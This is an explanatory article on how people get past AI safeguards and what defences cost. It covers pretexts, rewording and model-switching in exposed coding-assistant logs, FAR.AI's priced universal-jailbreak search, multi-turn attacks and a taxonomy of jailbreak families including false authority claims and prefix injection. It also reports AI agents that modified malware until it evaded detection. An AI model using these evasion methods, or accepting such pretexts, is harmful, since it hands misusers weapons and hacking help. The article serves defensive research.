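Nobody in the table had to invent a technique. When blocked, they tried a familiar excuse, a softer word or another service. Refusals still hindered some of them. The man with the hijacked televisions had to argue with the model over each repair to software he didn't understand, whereas a more skilled programmer could have finished it without the model.

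The most determined response to a block was to security products rather than AI safeguards. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware, and if so, modified and rebuilt it until they no longer did. Virtualization Review had warned about this rapid replacement of tools. AI had made the attackers' tools much easier to replace, but Anthropic also writes that none of the hacking operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique. They used recognisable methods: stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices.

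An attacker could use the same kind of loop to have software search for a wording that a model won't refuse. The Bitsight study found people already automating their retries. Experiments on how hard it is to find a new jailbreak are a better guide to how far this automation could go than cases where one sentence was enough to get past a refusal.

### Who is missing from the evidence?

The exposed logs come from people who were careless with their security. Hackers who encrypt their prompts may also secure their servers, so Talos would be less likely to find their logs. The logs also come mostly from coding tools, so they provide little evidence about people who seek help with biological or chemical weapons.

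Developers miss a different group, the misusers they never detect. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the company's sources as detection tools, its enforcement team, outside partners and public information, so a jailbreak that escapes all four never appears in a report. Anthropic also publishes only selected cases, which it describes as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse.

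Talos's sample leans towards careless people and Anthropic's published cases towards remarkable ones, but simple pretexts and rewording appear in both, so the simplicity is less likely to come only from how Talos found its logs. Neither source can rule out a small group of skilled attackers who use advanced jailbreaks and don't get caught.

The evidence also comes mainly from models that were easy to misuse. Only one of Anthropic's cases involved its Fable or Mythos models, and it was a case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers. This may be because the safeguards and access limits on those models worked. But Fable 5 was also available to the public for only about two of the nine months the report covers, and some misuse may have gone unnoticed.

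The success of simple methods doesn't show what people would do if those methods failed. Allodi and colleagues' work-averse attackers keep using an old exploit while it still compromises machines, and someone who can get help by claiming to own a server has no reason to learn a cipher. If developers closed off the easy pretexts, some users would probably give up or change models, and others might buy or copy a better technique, but the logs don't show how many would do each.

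### Honest users say the same things

Talos also found logs from someone who appeared to be a legitimate researcher in a private bug bounty programme. His instruction file listed the machines he could test, those that were off limits and the reward for each kind of flaw. The model helped him produce more than 40 findings with draft reports. His file was also a standing authorisation, and his description of the work closely resembled the pretext others used.

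The other techniques also overlap with ordinary behaviour. Programmers split large jobs into small ones, and most people describe their work in neutral words. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that the contest prompts would have been harmless coming from a real contestant. Talos says it is hard to tell whether some of the people in its logs were working for a client or had made up a story to get past the model's safeguards. Its analysts had time to study whole sessions and the files around them, whereas a classifier usually has to decide within seconds.

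Suppose that 10,000 people in one week tell a coding assistant that they own the server they want to test, and that 100 of them are lying. A classifier that blocked everyone who made this claim would stop all 100 liars, but it would also stop 9,900 honest people, who would make up 99% of those blocked. More training examples wouldn't help, because the classifier already recognises every ownership claim. The misusers' technique is to make that claim falsely, and the classifier can't identify false claims from their wording.

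Biasini told Axios that he had hoped the models would offer more protection, but that they were "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who do security research for a living. The models in the logs sometimes asked for proof, such as a link to a bug bounty programme or a written agreement. A link is weak evidence because many programmes are public and anyone can copy the address. It also doesn't show that the user will follow the programme's rules.

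The rest of the conversation can provide better evidence. For example, a home network doesn't normally have 2,000 televisions connected to it. In the bulk-email case, the names of the address lists suggested that the recipients were other companies' customers, and the model objected for that reason. After the sender claimed the recipients were his own users, the model suggested an explanation he had never given, that the names were just labels his team had put on its data exports.

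## How much does it cost to find another way past an AI safeguard?

Many of the misusers in the exposed logs got what they wanted by giving a plain excuse or switching to another model, so their cases show little about what it takes to beat a safeguard that resists those tactics. FAR.AI tried to measure the cost for its AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026. It ran the same jailbreaks against models from four companies and calculated what each success cost.

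### 1,500 attacks from 67 parts

Timm and colleagues took most of their 67 primitives from papers, code repositories and forums, and sorted all 67 by function. The 23 core strategies, such as role-play, carry the harmful request and can work alone. The 21 augmentations add something to the request, such as a persona or a false claim of authority. The 17 transforms change its form, for example by encoding the text or turning it into an image. The 6 follow-ups are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first answer.

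A variant has one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transform and an optional follow-up. The 21 augmentations alone can be combined in 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, ways. The other parts bring the total to more than 100 million variants, not counting combinations the researchers excluded as invalid. They drew 1,000 variants at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) built another 500 by hand.

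The researchers used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Testing every variant on every request across four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so they screened the variants first. They tested each variant on eight requests per domain and kept it if it worked on at least four. They then tested the remaining variants on 24 new requests and kept those that worked on at least half. Finally, they tested the variants that passed both rounds on all 72 requests and counted a variant as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 (75%).

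| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Average cost of each | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Above $14,000 (estimate) | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Above $14,000 (estimate) | 0 |

### Where the $58 comes from

The average cost is the money spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For Grok 4.5, 63 jailbreaks at $58 come to about $3,650, or $3.65 for each random variant. Since 6.3% of the variants worked,

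$3.65 / 0.063 ≈ $58.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same calculation is $5.00 / 0.018 ≈ $278. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on attacks that run over several messages, uses this formula with any unit of effort. It divides the average effort per target by the attack success rate, so the result includes the effort spent on failed attacks.

A real attacker needs one jailbreak, not 63, and wants to know that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tries variants in random order. This attacker tests each variant on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and gives the survivors a full test of 103 requests. The cost is roughly

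price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried × redundancy.

The redundancy factor is 1 if the working jailbreaks are all different. It rises if many are near-copies, because ten near-copies give an attacker fewer separate chances than ten different jailbreaks.

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of variants pass the short test and 2% are universal. The average variant takes 8 + 0.10 × 95 = 17.5 attempts, and the attacker tries about 50 variants to find a universal one, for a total of 875 attempts, or about $44. If the redundancy factor is 2, the cost doubles to $88. Without the short test, the attacker would need 103 × 50 = 5,150 attempts, which would cost about $258 even with no redundancy.

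On this measure, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs from $102 in the chemical domain to $206 in cyber, the most expensive of the four domains where researchers found one. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), instead gives the plain average for cyber, $24, and calls cyber Grok's weakest domain. The two estimates may differ because many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-copies or only just passed. The announcement also states that $58 was enough to get harmful information in every domain, but the researchers found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

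The scoring may partly explain the biology result. Three automated judges scored every reply, but when people checked 600 of the replies, they found that the judges had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks overall and a third of those in biology. If the judges missed a third of the successes for every biology jailbreak, one that worked every time would score only about 67% and fail the 75% test. The misses are probably less evenly spread than that, because ten expert-built variants passed in biology against the older Grok 4.3. Even so, there are probably more universal jailbreaks than the table shows, and the price of finding one is probably lower.

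### A price for something nobody found

Nobody can divide by zero jailbreaks, so the figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rests on the same reasoning as the 300 attempts needed to check Anthropic's 99% blocking rate. If n random variants all fail, the upper limit for the share p that works is approximately

p = 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 failures, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the variants work. An attacker who draws at random would then have to try at least 333 on average. Multiplying by the cost of testing a variant gives a lower bound on the price.

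Timm and colleagues put this bound at $14,200. They don't publish the price per attempt they used to calculate it, but if the bound rests on the 1,000 random variants, it implies about $43 per variant. That is roughly ten times what they spent on each variant for Grok and Gemini. At $5 per variant, the bound would be under $1,700. They give the same $14,200 for both strong models in every domain, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, so the bound can't show which of these safeguards is strongest.

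It is also a bound on the average cost. If 0.3% of variants worked, about one attacker in ten would find a universal jailbreak within the first 33 tries, at a tenth of the average cost. FAR.AI's comparison of $58 with $14,000 also mixes the two measures. If the second estimate is used for both, the gap between Grok 4.5 and the strong models is still at least 70-fold to 140-fold, depending on the domain.

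### What the price leaves out

All 1,500 variants were static. The researchers left out adaptive attacks because each one requires a long search against a live model, though they acknowledge that such attacks work better on the strongest targets. They also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. The prices cover only the use of the models. They don't include wages for the people who wrote the toolkit or any allowance for losing an account or getting caught.

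The expert red-teamer's variants worked 77% of the time against Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% for random ones. If they cost the same to test, the average cost of finding one that works would fall to about $5, though the real figure would be somewhat higher because more of them reach the longer tests. The red-teamer mostly exploited weaknesses that the random search had also found, but with more success. Random variants and the red-teamer's tended to work best on the same combinations of model and domain (the rank correlation was 0.93).

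The leaderboard doesn't account for false positives, and it counts only universal jailbreaks, although some attackers need help with just one plan. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, covertly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with attacks that used explosives or targeted the electrical grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that each produced a feasible plan in less than 12 hours. Safeguards reacted every time by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. The information was not new, but gathering it would otherwise have taken weeks or months. The tests came before Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so they don't contradict FAR.AI's results for those models, but they show that an attacker with one goal may need much less than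 a universal jailbreak.

### Does every weakness have a known defence?

FAR.AI used its tests to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily found combination of these techniques reliably gets practical help in the five domains. FAR.AI argues that any developer could meet this standard, because every weakness it found "belongs to a known class of attack" for which a defence exists.

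The first half of that claim was bound to be true, because FAR.AI built its attacks almost entirely from public techniques and so could hardly have found a weakness to an unknown one. The evidence for the second half is that two models withstood all 1,500 variants. This shows that some set of defences can stop them all, but not which defence stops which technique. The two models also seem to have stopped the attacks in different ways. Fable 5's filters blocked every plain harmful request before the model wrote anything. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters did this for only 2.8% of the technical chemistry requests, so other layers must have stopped the rest.

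Grok's history suggests that even a single company can find it hard to extend a defence from one domain to another. Grok 4.5 withstood the expert-built variants in biology that had worked on Grok 4.3, but in the other four domains it had at least about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. Its developer had evidently improved the safeguards for biology without blocking the underlying techniques. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast episode about the leaderboard, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, explains that companies started with biology and that the line between harmless and harmful requests is clearer there. Much of chemistry has both harmless and harmful uses. In computing, writing a rootkit, which hides an intruder's software, is not very different from writing a hardware driver.

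A known defence may also inconvenience honest users. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake ferments, it classified the question as biology and passed him to an older model. FAR.AI is probably right that Grok and Gemini could be much harder to jailbreak, but a company that copied Fable 5's defences would also get some of its false positives.

### How long do the strong safeguards hold?

An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than one who works through a fixed list. Davies reports that the time his team needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, but the team still broke every system it tested. Gleave estimates that breaking the strongest models takes a determined expert weeks. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a model with downloadable weights.

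More recent figures come from a contest in November 2026, when the security company Gray Swan invited the public to attack 24 models. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 0.3% of attempts (about 1 in 333) succeeded against the hardest model to break, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% (about 1 in 9) against the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These figures can't be compared with FAR.AI's prices because each success was a single harmful answer, which is easier to get than a universal jailbreak.

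The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for about $330 and 660,000 queries against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and for about $210 and 800,000 queries against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. People had previously spent more than 3,700 hours attacking the Anthropic system and had fully succeeded once.

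These prices are far below FAR.AI's $14,000, but the institute attacked earlier safeguards, and the two figures measure different things. FAR.AI's bound applies to random draws from a fixed set of techniques, and a better search can cost less. The $330 also excludes labor, which was most of the institute's expense. Its researchers needed months to develop the attack, and a researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce it with their help. At $5,000 a week, four weeks of work would cost about 60 times as much as the queries.

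### Can a developer notice 660,000 queries?

At one query per second, 660,000 queries take more than seven days without a break. An honest biologist may trigger a classifier now and then, but not hundreds of thousands of times with similar messages. Developers can therefore use the volume of requests to detect attacks that they often couldn't recognize from the wording of a single request. The institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, because improving the classifier alone may not be enough. Its test accounts were exempt from bans, and it thinks ordinary accounts would probably have lost access.

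Suppose a developer bans an account after 100 blocked requests, and the classifier blocks half of the 660,000 queries. The attacker then needs 3,300 accounts. If each new account requires a $5 deposit, the accounts cost $16,500, 50 times the price of the queries. Gleave recommends a minimum deposit for this reason, which makes replacing accounts expensive without requiring identification.

Bans are currently easy to get around. Anthropic does not allow accounts in China, yet Gleave says everyone he knows there has one, and resellers readily supply them. An attacker who spreads queries over thousands of bought or stolen accounts can keep each account below the limit. The developer then has to recognise that the queries belong together. This should be easier if they resemble each other, as the steps of an automated search often do. However, the institute has not published a test of how many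 such searches monitoring would catch.

### More messages, or another model?

Most attackers try again in the same conversation instead of running a search of that size. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study by the networking company Cisco, compared single-prompt attacks with attacks that adapt over several messages. It tested 15 commercial models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-message attacks.

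| Model | Success with one prompt | Success over several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

A model that resists single prompts can still fail when an attack continues over several messages. GPT-5.4's attack success rate rose ninefold in the longer attacks, for example, though all three Amazon models in the study did better against them. One test counts single prompts and the other counts attacks within a conversation, so the gap isn't due only to the extra messages. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters that companies add to finished products, and their prompts included milder material such as profanity, so the rates don't show how well any company's weapons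 safeguards work.

The study also sorted the longer attacks into five strategies, including role-play and gradual escalation. Averaged over all the models, the best strategy succeeded 29.9% of the time and the worst 20.0%. Within each strategy, success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points. An attacker in this study could gain much more by switching models than by switching strategies. This agrees with FAR.AI's prices and with the experience of the hacker who argued at length with one model and then got quick results from another.

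### Counting computation instead of queries

Success rates also don't show how much work the attacker did, since a test may count ten attempts with a fixed template the same as ten rounds of heavy optimisation. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), by researchers in Toronto and at the AI company Hugging Face, counts the arithmetic operations a computer performs during an attack. The researchers tested ten models with three kinds of attack. One used fixed templates, one refined its prompts step by step, and one used gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the model's output.

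Larger models were harder to attack with gradients, but size made little difference to template attacks, which need less computation. An attacker has no reason to use gradients while templates work, so a defence that only makes gradient attacks harder may not make the attacker's task any harder. The computation needed also varied by up to about five times between types of harm on the same model. Safety training with reinforcement learning raised the total, but some types still needed much less computation than others. A single price per model, like FAR.AI's $58, can hide such differences.

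Computation is becoming a small part of the expense. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) reports an attack that used fewer than 405 tokens (short pieces of text) per success on most of its targets, and about 1,405 on the hardest, the old Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At $10 per million tokens, 1,405 tokens cost less than two cents.

### The price of the second jailbreak

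All these figures are for finding a first way in. The case for blocking techniques depends on how much the attacker has to pay to find another, and FAR.AI's numbers allow a rough estimate. If Grok's developer blocked one of the 63 random jailbreaks by its exact text, 62 would remain, and the average price would rise from $58 to $59. If 50 of the 63 shared one primitive and the developer made that primitive useless, only 13 would remain, and the price would rise to about $281. That is a much larger increase, but a serious attacker could still easily afford it.

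The 50 is a made-up figure. Timm and colleagues measured how much each primitive adds to the success rate, but they did not disable one and repeat the search. Doing so would show how much more searching attackers need as a developer blocks the first technique, the second and so on. A slow increase would mean that attackers have plenty of substitutes.

Against weak safeguards, an attacker may not have to change anything. *Security Stress Test* (2026), another FAR.AI evaluation, found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But a working jailbreak for the strongest safeguards can take an expert weeks to develop, and that work is lost if the jailbreak is blocked. Such jailbreaks are becoming valuable secrets, like software flaws that only an attacker knows about. Their owners have a reason to use them sparingly, much like the network intruders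 who kept their exploits for years.

Automation weakens this effect because the hard work goes into building the search program, which the attacker keeps when a developer blocks the jailbreak it found. The UK institute spent months developing its search, but could then in principle replace a blocked jailbreak for a few hundred dollars, if the search still worked against the updated classifier. Developers can automate too, by training on combinations of techniques as ASCoT does. Timm and colleagues point out that a toolkit like theirs could generate millions of these combinations. Training on them should remove the cheap jailbreaks first. To make an adaptive search expensive as well, a developer has to interrupt it by detecting the traffic and closing the accounts.

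A developer can't rely on seeing an attacker's failed attempts if the attacker searches on another model. *Risk Under Pressure* found that gradient attacks developed on a stand-in model can carry over to a different target, which saves the attacker computation and lets the target's developer see few of the failed attempts. A guest on CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks from small open models that worked directly on leading commercial ones. Gleave thinks such transfer has become less reliable as companies' training methods have diverged. If he is right, attackers targeting the strongest models will have to do more of their searching on those models, where the developer can see it.

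## How can a safeguard be made to act on a technique?

Every jailbreak technique depends on something the attacker can't remove. Disguised text has to stay readable to the model, or the model can't answer it. A role-play still has to contain the request. A false claim of authority works only if the model accepts the user's word as proof. Someone who splits a task has to collect the pieces afterwards. A safeguard that targets one of these requirements should catch many variants of the technique. The level 5 rules in Summiting the Pyramid are based on the same idea.

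### Seven families of jailbreak

In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2026) ran a red-teaming challenge in which 48 master's students at Sapienza University in Rome each had two hours to jailbreak Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. Three of the nine tasks involved data: getting the model to show gender bias, show ethnic bias or violate someone's privacy. Three involved harmful or false answers: getting it to give information that could cause physical harm, give information that could cause other harm, or invent facts. The last three involved the model's instructions: getting it to break arbitrary rules, reveal a hidden word or leak the instructions themselves.

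The students produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, with about three adversarial prompts in each. They succeeded in 185 of them. The researchers labelled the techniques in every conversation by hand, using a taxonomy that combines earlier classifications with patterns they saw in the challenge. The taxonomy has seven families of techniques, some of which have subtypes.

| Family | How it works | Conversations | Success rate |
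|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Gradual escalation, false premises or many examples of a model complying | 198 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | Role-play, stories or a harmless-sounding context such as research | 696 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | Emotion, urgency, appeals to experts or plain insistence | 250 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | Distracting tasks, maths puzzles, fragments or very long prompts | 289 | 13.1% |
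| Goal conflict | Instructions that compete with the safety rules, such as an order not to refuse | 624 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims of administrator status or of an unlocked model | 100 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Misspellings, split words, ciphers or rare languages | 139 | 9.4% |
| No technique | A direct request | 110 | 6.4% |

The rows overlap because most conversations combined several techniques. In another 51 conversations, students mainly used trigger phrases that earlier research had found automatically, and 23.5% of those conversations succeeded. The families may rank differently on other models. Students broke the arbitrary rules in 48% of attempts, so any family they used often for that task looks stronger than it is. Encodings may also have done badly because a small model has trouble decoding them.

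The researchers then tested whether the taxonomy helps a detector. They gave GPT-5 the user's messages from 91 successful jailbreaks, leaving out the three tasks about instructions, and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. With the taxonomy, it recognised 13 jailbreaks it had previously missed but missed 2 it had previously recognised, a split that would rarely happen by chance. But the test contained no harmless conversations, so it can't rule out that a long list of tricks simply makes a detector more suspicious of everyone.

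GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques. On average, it identified 22% of the correct families without the taxonomy and 26% with it. For the more specific techniques, the figure rose from 14% to 20%. It is therefore safer to run each defence on every input, or to trigger it with a simple cue such as a long string of meaningless letters, than to build a system that first names the technique and then picks the matching defence.

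### Decoding the input first

A filter designed for plain text can miss a request in Base64, a standard way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Normalisation software deals with this by decoding standard encodings, replacing lookalike letters, removing invisible characters and translating other languages before the input reaches a classifier.

Some classifiers need less help from decoding than others. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a paper on AI agents that make payments, reports that one input scanner caught lookalike letters, invisible characters and text in several languages without any decoding, but missed Base64 and the percent codes used in web addresses. Attackers can also put one encoding inside another. To catch nested encodings, the paper proposes decoding the text repeatedly until it stops changing and scanning it after every step,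 but it does not test this.

Encoded text alone is no reason to block a message. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which presents a guardrail for AI agents, pairs encoding tricks with harmless requests that look similar. One is a request to decode a greeting. Another is a question about an order whose number mixes letters and digits, much like a word that an attacker has hidden among stray characters.

*Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how decoding changes the share of attacks and harmless requests blocked in models that read both text and images. In the paper's system, the model transcribes any image and restates an encoded request in plain words, and a separate classifier, or guard, screens the result. With a guard called LlamaGuard-3, transcription alone raised the share of image-hidden attacks blocked by 70 percentage points and the share of harmless requests blocked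 by 9 points. With another guard, WildGuard, the increases were 84 and 69 points, respectively. The harmless requests came from a benchmark of borderline cases, so ordinary users would probably see fewer blocks.

The results were worse against an attacker who could choose the best of eleven encodings for each request. On one model, this attacker succeeded on 89% of harmful requests with no guard, 66% with the best guard alone and 68% with the best combination of guard and decoding. Decoding stopped most of the individual attacks, but the attacker could switch to those that still worked, such as requests written as computer code.

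Decoding can also remove evidence of an attack. WildGuard blocked 92% of the image attacks when it read the raw transcript, but only about 69% after the model restated the request. Screening both versions reduced the attacker's success to between 43% and 69%, depending on the guard and model, but most guards would then have refused 83% to 91% of the borderline harmless requests. None of the combinations Zhang and colleagues tested reduced attack success to 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of those requests.

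A decoder also has to cover the output of tools, as the encrypted attack on Grok and Gemini showed.

### Restating what the user wants

A model can write a sentence about what the user is trying to get, then judge whether providing it would be harmful. If a user asks for a bedtime story in which a shopkeeper reads out the discount code, the model should write that the user wants the code. But the story may mislead it into writing that the user wants help getting a child to sleep.

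Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, trained classifiers to avoid this mistake. They chose 1,275 prompts that existing classifiers were unsure about, and had people describe each user's aim and decide whether it was harmful. They then rewarded an eight-billion-parameter model for giving the right verdict and for describing the aim as a person had. They scored it by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) with recall R (the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags):

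F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The model averaged an F1 of 0.836 over five tests. It scored 0.818 when its training rewarded only the verdict, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.815 without special training. The best version took about 25 milliseconds per prompt, while a simpler one took 5 milliseconds and scored 0.791.

On two of the datasets, the simpler version of the method erred mostly by labelling harmful prompts safe (almost two-thirds or more of its errors), often because its description repeated the cover story. On real conversations, it sometimes described a harmless aim correctly but still blocked the prompt because of an alarming word. Better training fixed many of these errors, but about 30% remained under all three methods the researchers compared. No classifier can match every annotator on such prompts, because the annotators themselves disagreed about harm. Their agreement was 0.55 on a scale where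 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) puts the same step inside the main model by training it to work out the intent of every instruction before it answers.

Restating a request removes its framing, which can itself be a useful warning. *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the framing and builds what is in effect a blocklist of strategies. A language model describes the strategy of each known jailbreak without the harmful topic, and the system stores an embedding of that description. When a new message arrives, the model describes its strategy in the same way, and the system retrieves up to five similar descriptions together with the attacks they came from. The model uses these as examples to decide whether the new message is harmful.

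Xiang and colleagues used eight attack methods to create variants of the stored jailbreaks. Only 5.7% of the variants got past the system, which blocked 2.2% of harmless requests, including some the researchers had made to look like jailbreaks. Against a simple classifier on embeddings of the messages themselves, one of the defences from *Rapid Response*, 44.7% of the variants succeeded. But Xiang and colleagues didn't compare their system with the retrained Llama Guard, the best defence in that study. Their variants also kept the strategies of the stored attacks, so the test doesn't show how well the system handles a new strategy. And the system needs at least two calls to a language model for every message, one to describe it and another to judge it.

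### Checking claims outside the conversation

Developers can train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, a fixed order of priority among the sources of its instructions. The developer's rules come first, followed by those of the company running the service and then the user's. Text from web pages, documents and tools has the lowest priority. A user who claims to be an administrator is still a user, so the claim shouldn't raise the priority of their instructions. The same should apply to a note that a user saves in the model's memory, such as the Russian-speaking fraudster's standing authorisation.

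Attackers can also use prefix injection, in which they add text that the model treats as an earlier exchange or tell the model to begin its answer with particular words. This succeeded in 31.1% of the conversations in which the Sapienza students used it, often alongside other techniques. A server that stores the real conversation can mark which messages the model wrote and treat anything the user pastes in as the user's own text. This is harder when a customer's software sends the whole history with each request, as many services allow. The developer then has to store or digitally sign the model's replies to recognise fake ones.

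The hierarchy determines whose instructions count, but it can't establish whether a user works at the shoe shop. The shop could ask staff to log in, and its server could send the bot confirmation that the account belongs to an employee. A coding assistant could ask someone who claims to own a website to place a particular file on it, and then allow security tests on that site only. Anthropic checks identity for access to a whole model by limiting Mythos 5 to trusted partners.

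Verification makes things harder for honest users. Students and hobbyists may have no employer to vouch for them, some people have good reasons not to identify themselves, and a technician handling a break-in may not have time to wait for approval. An attacker can also steal a verified account, and a real employee can misuse one. Models learn the instruction hierarchy from examples, so a clever prompt may still override it. The shop can avoid that risk by keeping the code out of the bot's instructions until an employee has logged in.

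### Adding up split tasks

An attacker who splits a harmful task into innocent pieces has to put them back together, so a defender can try to do the same. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) measured how much splitting helps the attacker. Across nine models and two tasks, the average success rate was 18.7% when the whole task was in one message, 26% when it was split over several messages in one conversation, and 37.4% when it was split over separate conversations.

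Their detector keeps an inventory for each user. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every conversation, a language model reads the assistant's answers and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). The user's words don't count, so a cover story can't change the result directly. If v₁, v₂, …, vₙ are the lists from n conversations, the inventory is

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ.

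A component stays in the inventory once it has appeared, no matter how many harmless conversations follow. For example, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) combine to (1, 0, 1, 0), which is half of a four-part attack. The system flags the user when the share of components in the inventory passes a threshold.

In a test on 336 histories, a detector that judged each conversation separately found 44.6% of the attacks, and the inventory found 75.0%. A third detector, which kept only the 20 most suspicious messages, found 72.0%. But adding 25 copies of one conversation to the history reduced the third detector's recall from 59% to 43%, and the inventory's from 73% to 66%.

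The inventory's scores imply a precision of about 95%, but precision would be far lower in real use, where attacks are rarer. If half of the histories were attacks, the detector wrongly flagged about 6 of 168 harmless ones. At the same rates, 100,000 accounts that include 100 misusers would produce 75 correct flags and about 3,600 false ones. A flag might therefore justify a closer look, but not a ban. The detector also finds only attacks that an expert has already broken into components, and it assumes that the attacker uses one account.

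*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens without that assumption. Suppose three accounts each ask for a different piece. One person may control all three accounts, or they may belong to three strangers with innocent reasons for asking. If the developer sees the same requests and account details either way, any monitor has to treat both cases alike, however well it understands the requests.

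The researchers built 91 tasks out of 365 pieces and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. They allowed a monitor to block at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated requests. None of the ten policies they tested stopped the attacks within those limits. On task types the defences had not seen, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and always by the second. Even a policy with perfect information about what each request provided had to block about 22% of the harmless requests for the same pieces to stop every attack.

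Better classifiers alone can't solve this problem. Sun and colleagues conclude that the developer needs reliable links between accounts, a cost for opening new ones, or control over how people use the answers. Gleave's minimum deposit is one such cost.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) also found that monitoring across conversations helps, but split tasks often get past the monitor. Realistic test data are hard to get because developers rarely publish their users' conversations. For the split tasks in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), for example, a language model wrote the assistant's answers and made up the output of the assistant's tools.

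### A detector that takes the input apart

*Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection* (Shavit, 2026) combines several of these steps in one program. A main model tidies the input, decodes anything that looks encoded and keeps both versions. It then cuts the text into overlapping chunks, and other models check each chunk, so that an attacker can't bury a request in a long document. Finally, the main model looks for pieces in different chunks that together form an attack.

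Shavit, who works at the security company Silverfort, tested the detector with three models on 400 attacks and 200 harmless prompts each.

| Model that checks the chunks | Attacks detected | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.0% | 2.0% |

GPT-5.2 detected 59.57% of attacks when it checked the whole input at once. That comparison is less reliable than the rest. No whole number of attacks out of 400 gives 59.57%, so this test must have used a different total. The reported precision of 100% also conflicts with a false-positive rate of 1.67%.

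The attacks came from AutoDAN, a program that evolves prompts which read like normal text. These prompts probably needed little decoding or reassembly, so the results are better evidence about chunking and repeated checks than about those two steps. A language model wrote the harmless prompts, and nobody tried to adapt an attack to the detector. Processing took up to three times as long as with the single check.

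### One request through the whole pipeline

Suppose the shoe shop's staff code has six characters, and the bot may confirm one of them to anyone so that employees can check whether they have this month's code. A customer writes that he is the area manager and that the bot approved him yesterday. He asks for a bedtime story about a talking boot and adds, in a sentence written backwards, that the boot should shout the third character of the code.

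The decoder turns the backwards sentence around and keeps the original. A model then restates the request: the user wants a story that contains the third character of the staff code. The server finds no staff login and no record of yesterday's approval, so the normal limit of one character applies. Finally, the inventory shows that this account got the first character on Monday and the second on Tuesday. The bot then offers a story without the code.

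The earlier steps don't have to block anything, because each passes what it finds to the final decision. This also protects honest customers. A child who writes backwards for fun gets a story, and a real manager who logs in can look up the code on the staff page. If four separate checks each independently blocked 1% of honest requests by mistake, together they would block about 3.9% of them (1 − 0.99⁴).

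The pipeline fails if the customer opens six accounts and uses each one to ask for a single character. Every inventory then contains only one permitted character. The shop could combine the inventories of all its users, but it would soon block real employees who each wanted to check a different character.

### Training against a shared internal effect

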